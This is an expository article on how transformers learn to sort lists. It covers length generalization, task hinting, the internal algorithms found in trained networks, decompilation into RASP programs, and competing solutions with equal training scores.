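The proof replaces a long input with a short one that has nearly the same effect on both transformers. In one layer, the output depends mainly on the proportions of the tokens that receive attention. A short input can approximate these proportions, so two transformers that agree on short inputs must nearly agree on long ones.

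The bound shows which properties make a task harder, but it is far too large to be a practical estimate. For a vocabulary of 100 numbers, |Σ|<sup>6</sup> alone is a trillion, while real networks generalized after training on lists of 35 numbers. The bound for two-layer transformers grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights, and there is no bound for deeper ones.

A small output error can also matter in sorting. In the hand-built network from the previous section, the signal that one copy of a number is still missing weakens as the number of copies grows. For any fixed permitted error ε, a long enough list makes this signal smaller than ε. Izzo and colleagues tested their predictions on tasks other than sorting. The error levelled off as the inputs grew, and did so at a lower value when the training inputs were longer.

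### Training changes that extend the range

Awasthi and Gupta improved their sorting networks with a method they call task hinting, which trains a network on a simpler related task alongside the main one. For sorting, the simpler task was to find the successor of a given number in an unsorted list. For example, given the list 5, 3, 1, 4, 2 and the number 4, the correct output was 5. Training alternated between the two tasks, and the network used the same weights for both except in the final output layer.

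They also tried the length-scaled attention from their proof, which multiplies the scores by β ln n for a sequence of length n, and let the network learn β. The table gives the share of lists sorted perfectly after training on 160 million examples with at most 20 numbers per list:

| Training method | 50 numbers | 100 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89% | 0% |
| Length-scaled attention | 99.4% | 45.2% |
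| Successor hints | 99.2% | 52.4% |
| Both | 99.7% | 64.8% |

The network did best with both hints and more repeats in the training data. It sorted 92.6% of 100-number lists when 10% of the training lists contained substantial repetition. Without hints, its accuracy stayed close to zero even with the added repeats, so a lack of repeats was not the only problem.

The choice of hint matters. Training the model to fill in the missing copies of a single repeated number helped only slightly, and training it to identify the rarer of two numbers made the results worse than no hint, even though a sorting model has to keep track of copies. Awasthi and Gupta think successor hints work because they match the method the network already tends to learn. This limits how widely hinting can be used, since someone has to know or guess that method first.

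### Does failure mean there was no algorithm?

Some researchers see failure on longer inputs as evidence that a network has only matched patterns. Dziri and colleagues suggested in 2023 that transformers solve problems by matching parts of them to examples from training, and some failures fit this account. Awasthi and Gupta describe a result by Jelassi and colleagues (2023), who added a few examples of a greater length to a network's training data. The network could then succeed at that length but fail completely on inputs one item longer, which is hard to explain if it had learned a general procedure.

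Attempts to extract programs from trained networks support the same conclusion. In their 2026 work on decompiling transformers, Huang and colleagues extracted programs for all eight algorithmic tasks on which networks generalized to longer inputs, including sorting, and for none of the three on which they did not. The method could miss an existing program, for instance if the network's token-wise steps don't split into simple parts, but Huang and colleagues think this is uncommon.

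A correct algorithm can fail because the parts that run it have limited precision. A program that adds numbers but stores the total in eight bits goes wrong once the total exceeds 255, but it still contains an addition algorithm. The sorting transformer that Awasthi and Gupta constructed by hand has the same kind of limit, set by the precision of its weights. So a network that fails on longer lists may still contain a sorting algorithm.

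Limited precision is a poor explanation for why a trained network fails at 100 numbers, however. A score difference of 10, which ordinary hardware handles easily, is enough to put 99.6% of the attention on one number out of 100. Training on short lists does little to produce differences that large, because with 20 numbers a difference of 6 already gives the right one a weight of 95%.

The gain from 0% to 45.2% with length-scaled attention suggests that weak selection was part of the problem. But Awasthi and Gupta trained those networks from scratch, so the networks may have learned a better method than the standard ones did. A more direct test would keep the trained weights and change only the attention. Veličković and colleagues did this when they sharpened attention in the network that looked for the largest item. The improvement was small, which suggests that the network's procedure would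 be inaccurate even if its attention did not spread.

Counting from one number to another is a clearer case of a single faulty part. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* gave trained networks random sequences in place of correct partial answers. The networks almost always added 1 to the previous number, even on sequences far longer than those in training. The networks that generalized poorly often wrote the end token too early, so they had learned the repeated step but not a reliable rule for stopping.

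## What trained sorting models compute inside

A length test can suggest that a network has learned a sorting algorithm, but it can't show which one. To identify the algorithm, researchers have trained small transformers only on examples of sorted lists and analyzed their weights. The simplest of these networks have one attention layer and no token-wise step, so two tables describe almost everything they do.

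### Successor search in the weights

Researchers call the two tables the QK matrix and the OV matrix. The QK matrix gives the attention score of each number in the list for each number the network might have just written. The OV matrix gives the amount by which attending to a number raises or lowers the score of each possible next number. Both tables are products of the network's weight matrices.

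In January 2023, Qi and Zhong trained networks of this kind with about 15,000 parameters. One of them sorted lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 14. Its QK matrix directed attention to numbers larger than the one just written, and attention scores were mostly higher for the smaller of these numbers. The largest values in its OV matrix lay on the diagonal, so attending to a number mainly raised that number's output score. Together, the two matrices carry out successor search, the method Awasthi and Gupta had to build by hand for their proof.

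There are only 3,003 ways to choose ten numbers from 0 to 14, so the network probably saw every sorted list in training. It got all of them right, but it could have done so by memorizing them. The weights are better evidence that it learned an algorithm, because they contain one search rule that applies to every list.

This rule can fail when the gap between neighboring numbers is large, because after writing a number, the network scores that same number above any number that is six or more larger. Gaps of seven or more cannot occur when a list contains ten of the 15 numbers, and only nine of the 3,003 sorted lists contain a gap of six. The network's loss was highest on one of those nine, which runs 0, 6, 7 and so on up to 14. Qi and Zhong think the network still sorts these lists correctly because all of them were in its training data, so it may combine a general rule with a few memorized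 exceptions.

Mateusz Bagiński and Gabin Kolly reported the same search that month in *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*. The search was clearest in networks with a single head (one attention operation within a layer), while networks with more heads developed more complex algorithms.

### A different algorithm for repeated numbers

Simple successor search skips repeated numbers, so Qi and Zhong also trained two networks on lists with repeats. One used causal attention, as GPT models do, so no position could use information from later ones. It received ten numbers from 0 to 9 and wrote the sorted list one number at a time. The other used bidirectional attention, which lets every position use information from the whole list. It received between one and ten numbers and returned the sorted list in one pass, so it could not use earlier outputs to choose later ones.

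The causal network sorted 98.6% of random lists and 96.8% of harder lists with more repeats, while the bidirectional network made no mistakes in the same tests. The causal network did worse even though its task seemed easier. Its lists always had the same length, and it could use the numbers it had already written as well as the whole input.

The bidirectional network had learned another algorithm. To find the number at place k in the sorted list, counting from zero, it gives each candidate x roughly the score

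f<sub>k</sub>(x) = (k + 0.5)x + min(0, a<sub>1</sub> − x) + … + min(0, a<sub>n</sub> − x)

where a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>n</sub> are the numbers in the list. It then outputs the candidate with the highest score. Each time x goes up by one, the first term adds k + 0.5, and every list number that x has already reached subtracts 1. The score therefore rises until x reaches the number at place k, and falls after that. For the list 31, 7, 58, 12, the scores for the second-smallest number (k = 1) are:

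| Candidate x | 1.5x | Amount subtracted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 12 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| 31 | 46.5 | 24 + 19 = 43 | 3.5 |
| 58 | 87 | 51 + 46 + 27 = 124 | −37 |

The highest score belongs to 12. Repeats need no special treatment, because each copy subtracts its own amount.

Each part of the formula has a counterpart in the weights. The network spreads its attention almost evenly over the numbers from 0 to 8, and each number contributes a curve that rises linearly to a peak at its own value and then falls. A token that marks the start of the text shifts the output toward larger numbers, and attention to it increases with k, which supplies the first term. The number 9 gets less attention, but its term is zero for every candidate up to 9, so this doesn't affect the output. The network has a separate rule for the smallest number in the list, which it finds by attending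 more to small numbers.

In a million further tests, Qi and Zhong found two lists that the bidirectional network got wrong. For the list 9, 0, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, it wrote 5 in second place, although the list contains no 5. By the formula, the score for k = 1 rises by only 0.5 per step between 0 and 9, so small inaccuracies in the weights could have moved the peak. A network that copied numbers from the list would be unlikely to make this mistake, so the error is further evidence for the proposed algorithm.

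### Why less information helped

The causal network appears to have mixed the two methods. For numbers from 0 to 4, it spread its attention fairly evenly, as the bidirectional network did. For numbers from 5 to 9, its attention partly favored numbers larger than the last one written, as in successor search. It often moved on to the next number at the wrong point. Given six 8s and four 9s, for example, it wrote seven 8s and three 9s.

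Qi and Zhong think that successor search is easier to start learning but harder to get right when numbers repeat. The network began attending to larger numbers early in training and only partly stopped later. The bidirectional network could not begin this way because it never received the number it had just written.

They tested this explanation by preventing the causal network from basing its attention on the last number written. Its loss fell from 0.015 to about 0.0003, it sorted every test list, and its weights developed the same peaked curves as the bidirectional network's. The unrestricted network could have used these weights too, but training did not find them. This supports one part of Chollet's objection, that gradient descent can miss a good solution that the network can represent, although here a small change to the set-up fixed the problem.

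### How the training lists shape the search

A network with several heads can divide the search among them. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) followed this process in a one-layer network with two heads, trained to sort ten different numbers from 0 to 50. The network learned to sort within about a hundred training steps, at which point both heads copied numbers from overlapping ranges. Later, each head came to cover its own set of ranges, and the loss fell further.

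The network also became simpler by one measure as the heads divided the numbers between them. The measure is lower when the weights can move further before the loss rises, because many nearby settings then work equally well. This happened even without weight decay, a common technique that pushes weights towards zero, though the division was then less clean. The result fits the idea that training favors simple solutions, but the measure is strictly valid only at a minimum of the loss, so its values during training are useful mainly for comparison with one another.

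Dividing the range among attention heads seems to help the network separate numbers that are close together. Suppose it has just written 10, and 12 and 15 remain. If attention scores fall steadily as numbers get larger, the scores of 12 and 15 differ by three times the slope. The slope must therefore be steep when the training lists have small gaps, and a head can have a steeper slope if it covers a narrower range. When Urdshals and Urdshals varied the average gap roughly tenfold, the product of slope and average gap stayed close to 0.5. Training made attention about as selective as the lists required, and making it more selective would have helped little.

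As a result, the network was less reliable at gaps that were rare in training. Urdshals and Urdshals divided the QK matrix into regions and measured the loss in each. In regions that handled between 3% and 30% of the training cases, the loss was between 0.02 and 0.04, or a probability of about 96% to 98% for the correct number. In regions for large gaps, which handled less than 0.5% of cases each, the loss was between 0.30 and 0.62, or a probability of about 54% to 74%. In one of these regions, the scores wrongly favored larger numbers over smaller ones.

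Qi and Zhong's network had the same weakness with its gap of six. Both networks use a general search, but the search depends on a table of scores that is accurate only where the training lists provided enough examples. The sceptics are therefore partly right. How well such a network compares two numbers depends on how often it had to compare similar pairs in training, although it doesn't interpolate between whole lists.

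The training data also determines whether the heads divide the range. Urdshals and Urdshals trained networks on lists with average gaps of about 4 to 5 and varied how much the gaps differed. When the variance of the gaps was below about 7, one head did nearly all the sorting and the other was almost inactive. Between about 7.6 and 10.5, one head copied numbers while the other lowered the scores of the numbers it attended to. Above that, the heads divided the range.

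The opposing head mattered little. In a network trained on lists with an average gap of 2.2, Urdshals and Urdshals replaced this head's output with its average over all inputs. The network's accuracy stayed the same and its loss rose slightly, so the head had only slightly raised the probability of answers that were already correct. Networks can therefore sort equally well with quite different internal arrangements, and some of the structure researchers find inside them may barely affect the answers.

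### Translating a network into a program

In these studies, people inspected the tables and described the algorithm in words. Huang and colleagues (2026) automated much of this with a method that decompiles a trained transformer into a RASP program in two steps.

The first step rewrites the whole network as a program without simplifying it. The coordinates of a network's internal vectors usually have no obvious meaning, so the program uses variables with one entry for each possible token or each position. In a GPT-style network, the vector at each position starts as the sum of a token part and a position part. Either part of the query can combine with either part of the key, so each attention score is a sum of four terms. The program for a network with one layer and one head has four "select" lines for these terms, two lines that average tokens and positions, one line for the token-wise network,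 five that turn the results into output scores, and a final softmax.

These 13 lines reproduce the network exactly if its normalization steps are linear. Normalization subtracts a vector's average from its entries and divides them by their spread, which differs from input to input. Huang and colleagues make this step linear by replacing the spread with a constant. If this changes the outputs too much, the method fails.

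The program grows very quickly with the number of layers, because it has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network. With four layers and four heads in each, it would have 16,201,616 lines.

The second step therefore removes the lines that don't matter. The method places an adjustable gate on each connection and tests the effect of replacing the information passing through it with a constant. An optimizer then searches for gate settings that keep as few connections as possible while staying close to the network's predictions. It starts with large groups of connections, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines. Only three lines were left for the four-layer network, which had learned to find the most frequent letter in a text.

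Finally, the method replaces learned operations, where possible, with standard ones from a small library, such as "select the tokens equal to the current one" or "select the previous position". If no standard operation fits, it simplifies the learned table by removing entries that don't matter and rounding the rest.

Huang and colleagues choose the shortest program that agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs. A program agrees on an input only if it makes the same prediction as the network at every position in the answer. For lists of 100 numbers, the 90% threshold requires agreement on about 99.9% of individual numbers, if disagreements are independent. Because programs are compared with the network's own answers, a correct sorting program would be rejected if the network sorted badly.

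The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested on inputs of 51 to 150. The 90% requirement applies across all lengths up to 150, so a program must also match what the network does on inputs longer than those used in training.

### The extracted sorting program

The sorting network had one layer and one head, and its lists contained different numbers from a vocabulary of 150. Its program has five lines. Suppose that the text so far is 10, 15, 4, 9, separator, 4, 9, so the next number should be 10:

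| Line | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score each token in the text against the last one, using a learned table | 10 gets the highest score, followed by 15 |
| 2 | Average the tokens, weighted by the softmax of their scores | Mostly 10, with some 15 |
| 3 | Sharpen the average | 10 stands out clearly |
| 4 | Use the result as scores for the next token | 10 has the highest score |
| 5 | Apply softmax | 10 has the highest probability |

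The learned table encodes the successor search by giving the highest scores to numbers slightly larger than the last one written and lower scores to numbers further above it. The separator has its own row, which gives the highest score to the smallest number in the list, so the output starts with that number.

The program stops when no larger number remains, which here happens after the network has written 15. All the scores in that part of the table are then similar, so attention spreads over the whole text and no number gets a large weight. As a result, the operation in line 3 produces the end token. A hand-built network can use a special default target to trigger the stop, but the trained network uses the spread of attention instead.

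Pruning removed every term that involved positions, so none of the program's five lines depends on a particular place in the list or on the list's length. This helps explain why the network could sort lists longer than any in its training data.

The network sorted 97.8% of lists of up to 50 numbers and every test list of 51 to 150 numbers. The vocabulary of only 150 numbers probably explains why it did better on longer lists. Longer lists have smaller gaps between neighboring numbers once sorted, averaging about 14 in a list of ten and always 1 in a list of all 150. If this network, like the ones Urdshals and Urdshals studied, is weakest at large gaps, longer lists are easier for it and the length test is less demanding than it looks, especially at 150 numbers, where every list has the same sorted output.

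Huang and colleagues got consistent results when they trained the one-head network ten times from different random starting weights. All ten networks handled longer lists and yielded programs. Pruning left the same connections in every network, and the learned tables were very similar (average correlation 0.96). Small differences in the final simplification led to two versions of the program.

The program still doesn't fully describe the network. After pruning, it sorted 95% of lists correctly and matched the network on 95%. Later simplifications reduced both figures to 90%, the lowest match Huang and colleagues accept. The network was more accurate than the simplified program, so the discarded details must matter for some lists.

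The five-line program is also more complex than it sounds. Line 1 refers to a table of about 22,500 scores, one for each pair of numbers. In line 3, no standard operation matched the trained token-wise network well enough to replace it. The library includes an operation that keeps only the largest entry, but the trained network also has to detect when to stop, which may be why the replacement failed. Huang and colleagues worked out what this network does by examining its outputs for sample inputs. Sorting is not unusual in this respect, since standard operations replaced only 34% of the select operations and 19% of the token-wise ones across all the programs they report.

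### What a failed extraction means

The method succeeded on exactly those algorithmic tasks where networks generalized to longer inputs. Among formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules, networks generalized on 14, but the method produced programs for only nine.

For the other five languages, the networks gave perfect answers even on the longest inputs, but making the normalization linear changed their behavior too much for the extraction to work. One of these languages consists only of repetitions of "abab". A network that handles it perfectly at up to three times the training length presumably follows some rule, so a failed extraction doesn't show that a network has no algorithm.

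Huang and colleagues also retested six networks that were nearly perfect at the training lengths but failed on long inputs, now requiring a program to match the network only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. This greatly improved the results for three of the six, so they may use a fairly simple method that works only on short inputs. It made no difference for the other three, which suggests that even their correct answers come from a complicated computation.

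The evidence that a network has learned an algorithm is how short its program becomes, since the method's first step always produces a program if normalization is linear. Most networks that failed on longer inputs could not be pruned very far, even with their original normalization, although they were similar in size to the ones that generalized. The program's variables also correspond to the network's vectors through linear maps, rather than the very flexible maps that can make any algorithm fit any network.

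The language still affects what the method can reveal. The network that adds numbers by combining angles on circles would probably appear in this language as a program that looks up the sum of two numbers in a table. The program would give the right answers, but it would not show the circles. Similarly, the scores in the sorting program may come from a simpler representation of numerical order that the table does not show.

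Pruning is also a limited causal test, because it shows only that the remaining parts are enough to reproduce most of the network's answers. A stricter test would change an intermediate result, such as the number that receives the most attention, and check whether the network then makes the specific mistake that the program predicts.

A program may also describe a network at only one point in its training. Huang and colleagues extracted programs from two points in the training of a network that learned to copy text in which no pair of neighboring tokens repeats. The earlier program matches the last two tokens separately and adds the results, while the later one first combines three tokens into a single variable. The network copied longer texts almost perfectly at both points, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed the change in method.

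All of these networks are small, and each learned a single task. The method also requires a learned vector for each position, but most current language models encode positions differently. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be reduced to a short program, because its training text is so varied. It might still contain short programs for particular tasks. One known candidate is the copying done by attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. The program extracted from a network trained to copy text without repeats works in much the same way.

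## Two learned ways of sorting with the same training score

One attention layer is enough to sort a list without repeats, as the five-line program that Huang and colleagues extracted illustrates. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues gave a network a second layer it didn't need and trained it many times from different random starting weights. They found that it learned to sort in two different ways. Both sorted random lists of the training length perfectly, but only one worked on much longer lists.

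### One layer more than necessary

Each network had two layers, with one attention head per layer and no positional encodings. Each training example consisted of 16 different whole numbers in random order, a separator, and the sorted list. In many experiments, the numbers ranged from 1 to 256. Training used 4,096 new lists at each of 60,000 steps, or about 246 million lists. There are about 10<sup>25</sup> ways to choose 16 numbers from 256, so the networks can't have memorized the answers. Every run used the same lists in the same order, and only the starting weights differed.

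After training, the researchers removed the second attention layer from each network, kept the token-wise step that follows it, and tested the network again, a method called ablation. Almost all the networks either still sorted every list or sorted almost none. Removing the first attention layer made every network fail. Gatmiry and colleagues call a network "single-stage" if it works without the second attention layer and "two-stage" if it doesn't.

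They then tested the networks on lists of up to 256 numbers. The two-stage networks stayed almost perfect at every length, while the single-stage networks became less accurate as the lists grew. Both groups had scored 100% on random lists of 16 numbers, so that test could not have revealed the difference. Bayless's 90% score came from the same kind of test.

### Runs of consecutive numbers

Single-stage networks fail even on lists of 16 numbers when the list is a shuffled run of consecutive numbers, such as 47 to 62. Two-stage networks can sort these lists.

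Random training lists almost never look like this. When 16 numbers come from the range 1 to 256, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is about 15. About 6% of the gaps are 1, so the training lists include many isolated pairs of close numbers, but the chance that all 16 numbers are consecutive is about 2 in 10<sup>23</sup>. In a random list of 128 numbers from the same range, half of the gaps are 1. The network therefore probably has difficulty with clusters of close numbers rather than isolated pairs, since clusters are rare in short lists but always present in long ones.

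The attention patterns fit this explanation. In a single-stage network, attention goes mainly to the correct next number, but some goes to larger numbers nearby. At the training length, about 3.6 tokens each receive more than 4% of the attention. The network sometimes gives the right answer even when the wrong token receives the most attention. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that attention selects a few candidates and the token-wise networks then pick one. This hypothesis would explain why crowding is harmful. On lists eight times as long as those in training, the number of candidates rises to 8.7, compared with 3.1 in the first layer of a two-stage network.

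The one-layer networks that Urdshals and Urdshals studied had the opposite weakness, because large gaps were the rare ones in their training lists.

Gatmiry and colleagues found both weaknesses when they varied the length of the training lists and kept the numbers between 1 and 256. Single-stage networks trained on lists of 32 numbers got 89% of the numbers right when sorting 32 consecutive numbers, while those trained on lists of 64 made no mistakes on 64 consecutive numbers. But longer training lists reduced the largest gap a network could jump across, and each network failed abruptly beyond its limit.

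Two-stage networks usually handled larger gaps than single-stage ones, but they had a limit too. So they don't sort every list correctly either, even though their method works on lists far longer than those in training. Testing them on longer random lists would not reveal this flaw.

### How the two layers divide the work

In a two-stage network, the first layer seems to deal mainly with small gaps and the second with large ones. Three findings support this.

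As the gap grows, the first layer's attention shifts away from the unsorted list and toward the separator and the numbers already written, neither of which can be the next number.

The damage from removing the second attention layer also depends on the gap between the last number written and the next. Most two-stage networks still choose the right number every time when the gap is 1. A further breakdown shows that the size of the gap doesn't fully determine the damage. Without the second attention layer, accuracy at a gap of 1 was poor when the number just written was small and close to perfect when it was above about 250. At a gap of 50, accuracy was near zero regardless of the number just written.

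The strongest evidence comes from interventions on 23 two-stage networks trained on lists of 32 numbers from a vocabulary of 512. In one intervention, the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a number of their choice, but let the change affect only the path that bypasses the second attention layer. In the other, they redirected the second layer's attention. In both cases, they checked whether the network output the number they had chosen.

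When the correct number was one larger than the last, both interventions could change the answer, though their effect varied between networks. In about 20% of these cases, either one alone was enough. Redirecting the first layer had much less effect at a gap of 10 and almost none at 20, while redirecting the second layer still worked nearly every time. Unlike ablation alone, these interventions show which layer controls the answer at each gap.

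At medium gaps, the layers appear to work together. The second layer attends most to the correct number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first. Gatmiry and colleagues propose that the first layer supplies an upper bound, which lets the second search a narrow range instead of the whole list.

Suppose the network has just written 250 and still has to write 263, 290 and 340. If the first layer attends to 290, it has picked the wrong number, but 290 is still an upper bound on the correct one, because the correct one is the smallest number left. The second layer then only has to find the smallest number between 250 and 290, which is 263.

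To test this idea, the researchers fixed the last number at 250, forced the first layer to attend to various larger numbers, and recorded where the second layer's attention went. It usually landed between 250 and the chosen number, and it moved up as that number increased, until it levelled off near 300. When they split the first layer's attention equally among two, three or four numbers, the second layer's attention tracked the smallest of them more closely than their average.

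The first layer's target influences where the second layer attends. The researchers showed this mostly for a single starting value and with artificial attention patterns, and the relationship did not hold for targets very close to 250. They have not shown that the upper bound lets the networks sort longer lists. Testing that would require disabling the bound while leaving the rest of the network intact, then measuring accuracy at each length.

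Some indirect support comes from networks trained on very short lists, which varied widely in how well they handled long ones. Among two-stage networks trained on four numbers, those whose first layer attended more to the unsorted list at gaps of 1 were more accurate on lists of 256 (correlation 0.77). Networks whose second layer selected from fewer candidates also did better. But these are correlations, and some other property of the networks could explain them.

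A second attention head also removes the failure. Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer networks with two heads per layer, in a set-up where every network turned out to be single-stage. All of them sorted long lists, as did one-layer networks with two heads. The failure therefore comes from doing the whole search in one attention operation, and a second layer is only one way to avoid it. The two heads may divide the work, as they did in the network that Urdshals and Urdshals studied, but Gatmiry and colleagues did not examine how. Since language models have many heads per layer, this failure may not affect them.

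Networks with four layers and one head per layer used anywhere from one to all four of their attention layers. Those that relied only on the first layer failed on long lists, and the others succeeded. The explanation for two layers doesn't simply extend to four, because the researchers found no clear division of gaps between the layers and no steady narrowing of the search.

### Small changes that decide the outcome

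The researchers could control which solution a network learned by changing the initialization scale, which is the typical size of the random, near-zero weights a network starts with. The table shows the effects of this scale, the vocabulary size, and the network's width (the length of the vector at each position).

| What they varied | Setting | Two-stage networks |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization scale (vocabulary of 128) | Both layers 0.010 | 26% |
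| | First layer 0.010, second 0.013 | 100% |
| | First layer 0.012, second 0.010 | 0% |
| Vocabulary size | 64 | Almost none |
| | 512 | Most |
| Width (vocabulary of 256) | 32 | 100% |
| | 80 | 0% |

A difference of 0.002 or 0.003 was enough to move all 100 networks in a condition to the same solution. Gatmiry and colleagues think that a layer with larger starting weights receives larger adjustments early in training and so develops useful structure sooner. If the first layer quickly learns the whole task, almost no error remains to train the second. In single-stage networks, the second layer almost never attends to the number the network is about to write, which is consistent with this account.

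When the researchers made the second layer's starting weights too large, some two-stage networks did worse on long lists, apparently because they relied too much on that layer. Scaling both layers' starting weights together had less predictable effects. Very small weights gave roughly equal numbers of each solution, very large ones gave almost only single-stage networks, and the results in between followed no simple pattern.

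The effects of vocabulary and width suggest that a network uses the second layer when the task is hard relative to its capacity. One attention layer has more numbers to tell apart when the vocabulary is larger, and more room to represent them differently when the vectors are longer. In this experiment, wider networks were less likely to sort long lists, despite having more capacity and the same perfect training score.

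These results bear on Chollet's objection about training. Training found weights that sorted lists of 16 numbers perfectly, but whether those weights also sorted lists of 200 depended on the random starting point. Both solutions had the same training score, so the score did not favour either one.

### A task where the simpler solution does better

Gatmiry and colleagues found the opposite on a related task, where networks that used one attention layer were more accurate on longer lists than networks that used two. They trained the same kind of network to write only the smallest number in a list. The training lists again had 16 numbers, this time from a vocabulary of 4,096 and with repeats allowed.

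Two-stage networks made more mistakes than single-stage networks when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more often in longer lists. They made fewer mistakes when numbers were repeated.

Repeats may be a problem because the attention on copies adds up. If the next number occurs n times, the minimum's attention score must exceed that number's score by more than ln n to outweigh all the copies. For 20 copies, the gap must be more than about 3. The researchers suggest that a second layer helps the network make such sharp distinctions. They leave open why crowding harms single-stage networks in sorting and two-stage networks in finding the minimum.

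A third task was to pay out a sum in coins by always taking the largest coin that fits. Given coins of 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 30, the network had to write the amount left after each coin: 18, 6, 1, 0. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins, but the link was weaker and the networks did not fall into two clear groups.

### Simplicity and generalization

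Many researchers expect training to favour simple solutions and simple solutions to generalize well. The RASP-L conjecture combines these ideas. The single-stage networks aren't a clean counterexample to it, even though sorting has a one-line RASP-L program, because the conjecture also requires varied training data and the lists in this experiment all had the same length.

A more basic problem is that the classical theorems of machine learning give no reason to expect the simpler network to generalize better. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, these theorems are about the simplicity of a whole class of models. If the class is limited enough, a model's accuracy on the training examples is probably close to its accuracy on new examples from the same source. No such theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model with how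 well it generalizes. Single-stage and two-stage networks belong to the same class, since they differ only in their weights. The theorems also don't cover longer lists, which come from a different source than the training lists.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe how a preference for simplicity can either help or hurt. Their idealized learner chooses the model that minimizes

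(bits needed to describe the model) + N × (average extra bits needed to encode each answer)

where N is the number of training examples. With few examples, the first term dominates and the learner may choose a crude shortcut. With more, it can pay for a more complex rule that also works in new conditions. With still more, it may switch to an even more complex rule that exploits peculiarities of the training data and fails elsewhere. Networks trained to classify altered images of handwritten digits went through these changes roughly as the theory predicted.

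This helps explain why training can produce the simpler solution on one task but not on another. It doesn't explain why the same data produced two kinds of sorting network. If both fit the training lists equally well, the idealized learner would always end up with the one that has the shorter description, but real training gave different results from different starting weights.

Other experiments cast doubt on a general rule in favour of simplicity. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) replaced ReLU with activation functions learned for particular datasets. The networks generalized better, which the paper attributes to more complex solutions.

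Single-stage networks also may not be simpler in every sense. They use fewer attention layers, but their one layer has to rank numbers across the whole vocabulary. In two-stage networks, the second layer's scores vary more smoothly within the narrow range it searches. A complete description of a two-stage network might therefore be no longer than that of a single-stage one, despite its extra layer.

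### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had already reported two solutions with the same score for modular addition. The researchers trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Many of the networks placed the numbers around circles but seemed to use the circles in different ways.

On a 12-hour clock, 10 lies at 300 degrees and 3 at 90. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is equivalent to 30 degrees, the position of 1. The "pizza" algorithm takes the point halfway between 10 and 3. For every pair of numbers whose sum is 1 on the clock, this midpoint lies on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line to get the sum, like finding a slice of pizza.

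The pizza algorithm has a weakness that the clock does not have. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right. It got 91.4% right with three circles and 100% with all of them.

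Here too, small changes to the set-up influenced the result. Networks with stronger attention tended toward the clock, and wider networks toward the pizza.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and the pizza are two implementations of one general method, not two algorithms. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on its own circle, and the network combines the groups to single out one number. In their view, the clock and the pizza differ only as two versions of a search program would if they stored their data differently.

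Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the implementations are nearly the same as well. They trained 703 networks of each type and found the pizza's midpoint pattern in both types, and also in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Their analysis covers only modular addition and relies on a simplified description of the neurons, though they checked that the description fits. The original measurements did show differences between the two types of network, so the disagreement is partly about how much those differences matter.

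By a similar argument, both kinds of sorting network perform successor search. That description is accurate, but it leaves out the difference that determines whether a network can sort 200 numbers. The clock and pizza networks correctly add all 3,481 possible pairs of numbers modulo 59, so they compute the same function, but the two kinds of sorting network give different answers on long lists.

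## Sorting through written intermediate steps

A network that writes only the sorted list has one pass to find each number. If it can also write down intermediate results, it can spread the work over many passes and reread what it has written. In principle this lets a transformer compute much more, but a long written procedure also has more steps where it can make a mistake.

### A sort written out swap by swap

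Suppose a model has to sort 3, 1, 2 and writes the whole list again after every swap. It always applies the same rule to the latest line: find the first neighbouring pair that is out of order, and copy the line with that pair swapped. If no such pair exists, it writes an end token.

| Latest line | First pair out of order | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 and 1 | 1, 3, 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 3 and 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
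| 1, 2, 3 | none | end token |

The model writes seven tokens, each in one pass through the network. In a two-layer network, a single pass is a chain of only two layers, because each layer can use only what the layer below it has computed. Writing a token extends the chain, since the token becomes input to the next pass. By the seventh token, the chain can be 14 layers long.

Each step is also simpler than successor search, which has to pick one number out of the whole list. A model can write the first item without sorting the list, because that item is the smallest number and a single attention layer can find it. *Augmenting Language Models with Composable Differentiable Libraries* suggests instead that a model without intermediate steps may have to sort the entire list first, which would be another advantage of writing them. Sorting doesn't need written steps, although they may make it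 easier to learn.

Sorting 100 numbers from reverse order takes 4,950 swaps of adjacent numbers, so a model that rewrote the list after every swap would write 495,000 numbers. Llama 3.2, a family of small language models from Meta, can take at most 128,000 tokens. With merge sort, a model that wrote the list once after each round of merging would need seven rounds, or only 700 numbers. Copying is also a weak point, since small transformers trained to copy text with repeats failed on longer inputs.

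The model could save space by writing only which positions it swaps. But then the network would have to work out the current order from all the swaps so far. For an arbitrary series of swaps, this is the same problem as tracking shuffled cups, which a transformer of fixed depth probably cannot solve in one pass.

### Simulating any computer

A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of internal state and symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A Turing machine can carry out any program that runs on an ordinary computer, including every sorting program.

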